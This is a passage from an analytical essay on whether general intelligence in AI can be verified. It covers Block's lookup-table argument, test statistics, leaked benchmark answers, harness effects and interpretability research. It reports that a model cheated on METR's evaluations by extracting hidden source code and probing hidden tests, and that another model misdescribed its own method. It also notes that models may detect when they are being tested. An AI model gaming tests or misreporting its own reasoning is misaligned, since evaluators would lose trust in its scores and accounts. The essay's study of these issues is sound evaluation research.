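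That is a demanding definition of generality. People cannot freely rewrite their brains, yet we count them as generally intelligent. A program that did almost all human cognitive work without altering its own code would meet most definitions of AGI in use. It could also learn, because a fixed program can store new information in memory and use it later. So generality rules out verification only if we define it to include unrestricted self-modification.

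Gumbau Mezquita also rejects having one AGI certify another, because the supervisor would need a supervisor, and so on without end. The regress does not arise in the same way for proofs. Finding a proof might require a very intelligent system, but a much simpler program can check each step, as Lean does for mathematics.

### What a proof of general intelligence would require

Proving that a program is generally intelligent requires a precise definition of general intelligence. The definition would have to state the tasks, how to mark the answers, how likely each task is, what resources the program may use and how well it must do. It should also not depend on exact ties. As with TimSort, a proof would establish only that the program has the stated property, and people could still dispute whether that property was general intelligence.

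The program would also need a structure that makes a proof possible. Hutter's AIXItl is an example, though impractical. Hutter could prove his guarantee about it despite Rice's theorem because he designed the program together with the argument for it.

For a trained language model, the obstacle is the number of possible prompts. Suppose a model takes prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always chooses the most likely next token, a checker could in principle run it on every prompt, so undecidability is not the problem. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such prompts, and nobody has found an argument that covers them all, like the argument about merging that covers all sorted lists.

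## Whether a system could pass the tests without general intelligence

Without a proof that covers every prompt, examiners have to rely on tests, which cover only the prompts they try. Even sensible responses to every possible prompt might not show intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would respond sensibly to anything an examiner might type, yet would have no intelligence at all.

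### Block's machine

The machine takes a Turing test that lasts up to an hour. Its programmers first write down every conversation that people could type in that time with one side always replying sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the examiner types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. After the examiner's second remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, and so on. The machine is a lookup table, a program that stores an answer for every possible input and computes nothing else.

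If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". But he thinks a machine with its own methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and so could Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours. He claims only that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so no behaviour can guarantee that a system is intelligent.

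### How large the table would have to be

If an examiner could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, the machine would need 1,110 stored replies for three turns and 1,111,110 for six. Real examiners have far more choice. People can speak 500 words in a few minutes, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

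Most of those strings are nonsense, but removing the nonsense still leaves too many to store. By a common estimate, English carries about five bits of information per word, as if a writer had 32 equally likely choices for each word. That leaves about 32⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁷⁵², plausible strings. The programmers could also store a single reply to each remark instead of every possible conversation. If the examiner types half of the words, the programmers would still need about 10³⁷⁶ replies.

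Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, but replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a word means. An examiner, however, has to judge a machine that exists.

### Programs that fit in the universe

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that a realistic test can rule it out. He first supposes that an examiner tries randomly chosen sequences of remarks and the machine responds sensibly to at least 75% of them. The machine can then very probably respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences. The chance that a machine without this capacity would do so well is at most about 1 in 500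 with 100 samples, and about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000.

Shieber then considers how much storage a machine would need to pass from memory. The machine could get through one known conversation by storing it, but to handle half of all possible conversations it would have to store half of them. He assumes that the universe could hold one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale at which physicists expect space to fluctuate, and calculates a total of less than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The number of possible conversations exceeds that total at a length of about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the examiner would need a conversation of only about 800 words to exceed it.

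A table on a real computer would fail much sooner. A two-terabyte file can hold a trillion 16-bit numbers. By Shieber's method, a table of that size could not cover all conversations longer than about nine words. A language model that can talk sensibly for an hour on any subject is therefore not looking up whole conversations.

Hector Levesque made a similar argument about arithmetic in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was arguing against Searle, who had imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Levesque replaced the Chinese questions with sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10²⁰⁰ such lists, so a book containing all the answers would not fit in the universe. The book has to give a method instead, and Levesque argued that a person who follows the method is really adding.

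Both arguments imply that success is good evidence that a program computes its answers, but a pocket calculator does that too, and it is not generally intelligent. Many small programs fall between a complete table and a general intelligence. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist. If someone mentions their father, it may reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It fooled people in short conversations. Block suggests that a mixture of stored conversations and such tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions.

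Shieber claims only that Block's argument against the Turing test fails, not that the test is sufficient. His calculation assumes that the examiner chooses at random from all possible conversations. Real examiners tend to ask similar questions, so developers can prepare for those without covering the rest.

### Borrowed intelligence

One of Block's other examples needs hardly any storage. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and continues in this way. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but the two are really playing each other. Shieber compares this with a fraud in computer security, in which an impostor passes an identity check by forwarding every question to the real person and returning the answers.

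A firm could pass a test the same way, by secretly sending the questions to human experts. The examiner can prevent this by cutting the machine off from the outside world, but then relies on knowing what the machine is connected to, as well as on its answers. Block's point therefore applies in practice as well as in principle, because the same answers can be good or poor evidence depending on where they came from.

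Block's argument is weaker when the machine computes more of its response itself. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so responds exactly as that person would. Its size would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He thinks it would not be intelligent, but by Deutsch's reasoning an accurate enough copy of a brain would think. According to Shieber, Block later said he had gone too far in his claim about a similar machine that simulates a person's psychology.

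### What 300 successes show

Suppose an examiner gives a system 300 tasks and it completes them all. If it failed 1% of such tasks, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The examiner can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. After n successes and no failures, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

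A failure rate of 1% per step can still be too high for long projects. If a project has 100 steps and the system cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete the project only 37% of the time.

The limit also applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a fifth of a user's work is of a kind missing from the test, the system could still fail on about 21% of that user's work overall. Majumdar's fragility result rests on a similar change in the mix of tasks. Repetition also weakens the evidence. If the 300 tasks are 30 variations on each of ten problems, they may provide little more evidence than ten separate tasks, and ten successes only put an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate.

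A perfect test record can be much weaker evidence than it appears if a firm tests many versions of a system and reports only the best one. Suppose a firm tests 20 versions on 300 tasks. If each version has a 1% chance of failing any task, and all failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version will complete all 300.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

The calculation assumes that a system gets a mark whenever it does the task, and never otherwise. Neither assumption was reliably true of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. In each problem, a model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests then check the model's repair.

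OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description never mentioned that name. In another, the description covered only one fault but the tests checked repairs to three, so a model could repair the fault described and still fail.

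These faulty problems also helped reveal leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's recorded reasoning included information about the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

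If those 82 problems are impossible without inside knowledge and the rest are sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A score above that would be evidence of leaked answers rather than greater skill. The true limit is uncertain, because some of the 82 may just be very difficult and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the leading models' pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

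### Cheating during a test

A model may also find the answers during the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

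| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success rewards the ability to break the test, which is a different skill from the one being tested. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

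METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so an examiner cannot assume they will behave the same way in ordinary use.

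### Two scores for one model

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so extra actions lower it even if the player finishes the game.

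ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every firm's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
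| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, although they came from different effort settings. The model did far better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

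Which score matters depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different firms, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory its makers designed for it. If the claim is that the whole system is an AGI, there is no obvious reason to exclude that memory, since we let people remember how they chose their last move. But the harness has to be general, because if the developers had put a maze-solving program into it, a high score would partly reflect the developers' intelligence.

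On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and had said when launching the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider adapter. The thezvi newsletter *AI #197* judged that the same model had the intelligence but had become worse in many ways that matter to users. This is one user's impression, but it concerns everyday work, which the games do not measure.

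Faisal also reports that four teams in a public competition had scored over 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best scored 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% the year before. A program built for a puzzle competition could score this well without being able to do anything else.

### When a capable system fails

Poor test conditions can also hide an ability. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, because it had completed commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move.

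When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed older messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model on games that anyone can study, so this is not independent evidence. ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the explanation more credible. OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a player is less capable than most people.

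Examiners also have to decide which tools to allow. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, the model built maze solvers and planning programs for the games. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so the organisation treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The results are still relevant to AGI, because many people use computers at work, and an examiner who wants to know whether a system can do that work should let it use one too.

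An examiner can change the format or supply a missing tool and repeat the test, but this may not help if the system refuses to take part. Block notes that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently if it believed that doing so was against its interests, and Deutsch thinks any AGI would be free to refuse a test.

If a firm tries 50 harnesses on the same tasks and reports the best result, chance can raise the system's score unfairly, just as it can when the firm tests 20 versions of the system. The firm can avoid this by choosing the harness on practice tasks and fixing it before the examiner reveals the real ones.

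### Better tests and what would settle the question

The most direct protection against leaked answers is to keep the tasks secret. But Shieber points out that only the examiner knows whether the questions were secret and freely chosen. A developer could arrange a demonstration around questions the system handles well, and the transcript would look just as impressive. Everyone else has to trust the examiner or test the system themselves. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer also receives the tasks during the test, so examiners need a steady supply of new ones.

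Tasks that did not exist during training are harder to prepare for. Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised that challenge, though it may have learned from similar games. Shieber notes that follow-up questions, as in Turing's oral examination, can also greatly reduce the chance of error compared with questions chosen independently.

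Testing systems on real work reduces the need for a rigid answer key. For its GDPval test, OpenAI has professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. A reviewer could accept a sound repair even if it used a different function name from the one an answer key would require. This kind of review is expensive, and Ng's job trials would take even longer. A system could also still cheat on real work, since a customer who checks only that software passes its tests might accept work that METR would count as a failure.

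More testing could settle whether a particular system depends on leaked answers or narrow preparation. The developers would first freeze the system and its harness. Several outside groups would then write tasks in fields and formats that the developers had not known about in advance. Skilled people would attempt the same tasks with the same tools, and the examiners would check the records for cheating. More testing would not settle Block's disagreement with people who define intelligence by behaviour, since they could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

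The most informative result would be the difference between the system's scores on familiar tasks and on new tasks that human test-takers found equally difficult. If it scored 95% on the familiar tasks and 40% on the new ones, preparation would explain much of the higher score. If it instead scored 94% on the new tasks, and did as well when other groups wrote them, anyone who thought it relied on shortcuts would have to explain why those shortcuts worked on tasks that its developers could not have foreseen.

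## What the inside of a trained network can show

When a system succeeds on unfamiliar tasks, a tester still has to infer how it did so. Roitblat's *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls this inference a logical fallacy, because a general method and one that works only for the test can produce the same answers. He is right that success does not prove which method a system used, but success on enough new tasks can make a narrow method very unlikely. If the system is a neural network, researchers can also examine the numbers inside it.

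### What engineers specify and what training finds

Engineers choose a language model's architecture (the pattern of arithmetic it performs), a large collection of text to train it on, and a training objective, usually to predict the next token. If the network gives the correct token a probability of p, its penalty is −ln p, so the penalty is 2.30 at a probability of 10% and 0.69 at 50%. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty.

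None of this specifies how the network should arrive at its predictions. Suppose the text contains "4,823 + 1,989 =". A network might give a high probability to 6,812 because it has stored that sum or because it has learned to add, and the penalty on this text is the same either way.

"It predicts the next word" therefore describes the training objective but doesn't specify what the network learned. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but that doesn't explain how people do arithmetic. The phrase also describes only part of current training, since developers usually train a model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers.

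Trained networks pose a problem for anyone who wants a theoretical specification, because the engineers who train a network can explain how they searched for a program but have to work out afterwards how the program they found works. A programmer who writes a sorting program, by contrast, can usually explain what each part is for.

Roitblat thinks the training process rules out general intelligence. He argues that people supply the data, the architecture and the choice of problems, among other things, and that the machine only makes simple adjustments to parameters. He doubts that such a machine could have an original insight like the one that solves the mutilated chessboard problem. If two opposite corners of a chessboard are removed, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners have the same colour. Roitblat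 does expect models to repeat insights of this kind once they have been published.

His list shows how much people contribute to building a network, but not what the finished network can do. People did not design their own brains either. His prediction about insights is about behaviour, so testers can check it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November would count against that prediction if it is correct and the main idea came from Claude.

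### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention takes each position, scores it and the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information at those positions. A further calculation then updates each position separately. The network processes all the positions in parallel, so a longer text does not go through more layers.

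Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this design limits what a transformer can compute before it produces a token. They assume that the precision of its numbers, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A circuit of fixed depth can then perform the same computation, using gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

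According to a standard conjecture, TC⁰ excludes some problems that ordinary programs solve easily, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups through any number of swaps, or solving systems of linear equations exactly. Nobody has proved that it excludes either problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) make this clear for linear equations in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*: TC⁰ may still contain every problem that programs can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

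The limit also concerns inputs that grow without end. To follow the ball through a fixed number of swaps, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results the same way, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and 18 are enough for 262,144. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real transformer's maximum input length. In principle, a network with a few dozen suitable layers could therefore handle any game that fits within that length.

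### How written steps lift the limit

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem does not cover a transformer that reads its own output. Most current language models do this when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. In the cup game, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, so it can work out each new position from just the previous one and the next swap. Every token it writes also gives it another pass through all its layers.

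Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, some of which assume an idealised form of attention.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of n tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
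| About n | Enough to follow the cups through any number of swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that programs can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a general-purpose computer can compute |

The proofs for the last two rows show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. The transformer has nowhere to store the machine's tape, so at each step it outputs the symbol the machine wrote and the direction the machine moved. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Adding up the moves shows that it is now at cell 1. The transformer uses attention to look up the symbol the machine wrote when it was last at cell 1.

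Under its assumption about precision, the one-pass theorem therefore applies to each token a current model produces, but not to a whole answer with written steps. The theorem does not rule out general intelligence in these systems. The positive results do not establish it either, because they show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to real trained models as a central challenge. The ability to carry out any computation is also not enough for intelligence, since a laptop with enough memory has that ability and is not intelligent.

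### Whether learning from human data is intractable

A second argument is that the right program is too hard to find. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows impractically fast. It concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". If this were correct, we could reject a candidate for AGI without testing it.

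In one thought experiment, an engineer has examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. The engineer must find a program, below a certain length, that behaves suitably in new situations slightly more often than random choice would. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, the program must behave suitably slightly more than 5% of the time.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains how the proof works. The proof uses a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The task is to determine, from examples labelled 0 or 1, whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. A fast learning method that worked on any data would solve this problem, because we could give it the examples and check whether the program it found beat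 a coin toss. If no fast method can solve the problem, no such learning method exists.

Guerzhoy accepts this conclusion about learning from arbitrary data. But the engineer only has to learn from human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules, and people rarely write random strings of letters. The proof does not use any fact about human behaviour, so it would equally show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which machines can easily learn to do.

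One might repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains some unlearnable data, such as messages that a person scrambles with pen and paper, using a method designed to be impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy replies that the person's written working might also be in the data, and that code for such methods is already publicly available. He claims only that this proof does not rule out learning human-like behaviour, not that he has shown it to be feasible.

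The theorem therefore covers a method that can learn from any data, and nobody building language models needs such a method. Even a correct version would be of limited use for identifying general intelligence. Proving that a good program is hard to find does not settle whether a program someone has already found is good, unless the proof also shows that nobody could have found one in the time available.

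Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible for a different reason. They think intelligence arises from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and must work in open-ended environments where past patterns don't reliably predict the future. They also reject the principle Deutsch relies on, that a computer can imitate any physical object. But people act intelligently in open-ended environments without an accurate model of them, so to rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine needs one.

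### A network whose method researchers recovered

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a small transformer trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. The researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right while failing on most of the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

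The researchers found the reason in the network's parameters. The network places each number on a circle, as if on a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It can do this by multiplication because of a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then compares the total with each possible answer. For numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, it calculates roughly cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. An answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998 when k is 1, but −0.69 when k is 42. The network combines a few values of k, so the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

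This is a general method for adding rather than a stored list of answers. A computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs in seconds to check whether it is ever wrong, but inspecting the network also explains why it succeeds on pairs it did not see in training. However, Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method because mathematicians already knew that adding angles on a circle amounts to this kind of addition.

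### How a large model adds

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer. Another determined its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

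The model's account therefore did not reliably describe its method. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this to people, who also sometimes invent explanations of their own mental processes. So a judge who followed Deutsch and asked how a system reached a discovery could not rely on the system's own account.

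This kind of tracing is laborious and often fails. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Finding and changing hidden steps

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, tests whether models use intermediate ideas that never appear in their output. It draws on a theory that many specialised processes run separately in the human brain, and that a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that all of them can use.

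The researchers looked for information that a model could put into words. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the network's activity would alter the score of each word in its vocabulary, for the next token and for later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives each word a direction in the network's activity. When the activity points strongly in the "spider" direction, the model is disposed to use that word at some point, even if the word does not appear in this answer.

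In one example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activity alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The swap produced the answer that fit the new intermediate idea in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also checked whether the direction for the intermediate idea just contained the final answer. If it had, swapping the answers directly would have worked at the same layers, but swapping the intermediate idea took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did.

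Another experiment tested whether different calculations use the same idea. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 (40%), and doubling their strength raised this to 101 (53%). The successes are evidence that the model often combines a shared idea with each question instead of storing a separate answer to it. The failures are harder to interpret. Success was lowest for numbers, which the model may represent in a way the lens misses.

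The directions that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity, but they affect its answers much more than this share suggests. When researchers swapped only the part of an intermediate idea that the lens captures, the answer changed as intended in 61% of trials on 90 two-step questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer as intended in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the captured part.

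### Outside assessments of the workspace study

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment before publication. Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inside of language models, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He reports that he and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with openly available parameters.

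The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic did not reproduce, which Nanda thinks may be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate idea. He suspects the questions were too easy, since a model might go directly from a general notion of "Frenchness" to Paris without first identifying France. So the Qwen result is weak evidence for step-by-step reasoning, although he finds Anthropic's evidence convincing.

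Nanda also distinguishes finding the quantities a network uses from finding how it calculates them. The lens mostly finds the quantities. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, 42 and 49 appearing in that order, but it does not show whether the model multiplies by a general rule or recalls that 21 doubled is 42.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also note that Claude, unlike a human, has no body and no lasting memory of events, and largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought in a human workspace. Their theory is about consciousness, not about whether a system with such a workspace can do most human work.

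### What researchers have proved about networks

These experiments cover only samples of prompts, because nobody could check them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. At a billion prompts per second, trying every three-token prompt would take about 35 hours, and trying every ten-token prompt would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

A proof can avoid this by covering infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose part of a network computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A computer can carry such ranges through the whole network, but they tend to become too wide. If a later step subtracts x from itself, the true result is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

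The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares programs that produce such proofs. A typical problem is to prove that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer. In 2022 the test problems included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. By comparison, Nanda's team tried the Jacobian lens on a version of Qwen with 397 billion parameters, nearly 2,900 times as many.

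Size is one difficulty. Another is that nobody can yet state exactly what a program would have to prove about general intelligence, as is possible for the images in the competition.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used knowledge of how small transformers work to shorten proofs about them. The transformers were trained to find the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The network finds the largest number by giving larger numbers more attention, so a proof that uses this fact can instead check how the network treats pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64² = 4,096. The proof must then show that nothing else in the network changes the result.

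Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and proofs gave stronger guarantees when that understanding was more accurate. The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. The researchers could not explain these errors, so a proof had to assume they all added up in the worst possible way. In a network with many layers, this assumption could easily make the guarantee useless.

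### Whether inspection can do without a theory

The researchers in these studies had some idea of what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could draw on the mathematics of circles, Gross and colleagues had an exact definition of the largest number in a list, and Gurnee and colleagues had a theory of the human brain. Nobody has a comparable account of general intelligence, so even a complete map of a network's methods would not by itself settle whether the network is generally intelligent.

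Without a theory, researchers might look for internal features that the most capable systems share and weaker ones lack, but they would first have to sort the systems by their behaviour. If their tests rewarded memorised answers, the features they found might be signs of good memorisation.

Inspection can still answer narrower questions that matter for the verdict. A successful swap, for example, is evidence that a model did not answer the two-step questions in the experiment from memory. If researchers find that a network uses a method that works for a whole class of inputs, as the network trained on addition did, they have reason to expect it to succeed on untested inputs of that class. Examiners can use a list of criteria, such as Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, to decide where to look. For instance, they could check whether a system that recalls last week's meeting has stored anything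 about it or is rereading a transcript. Morris and colleagues judge systems only by what they can do, but leave room for measures of this kind in future definitions.

It is harder to show by inspection that a system lacks an ability. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right length, which required it to track the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. An examiner who saw only the first reading might have concluded that the model was not counting.
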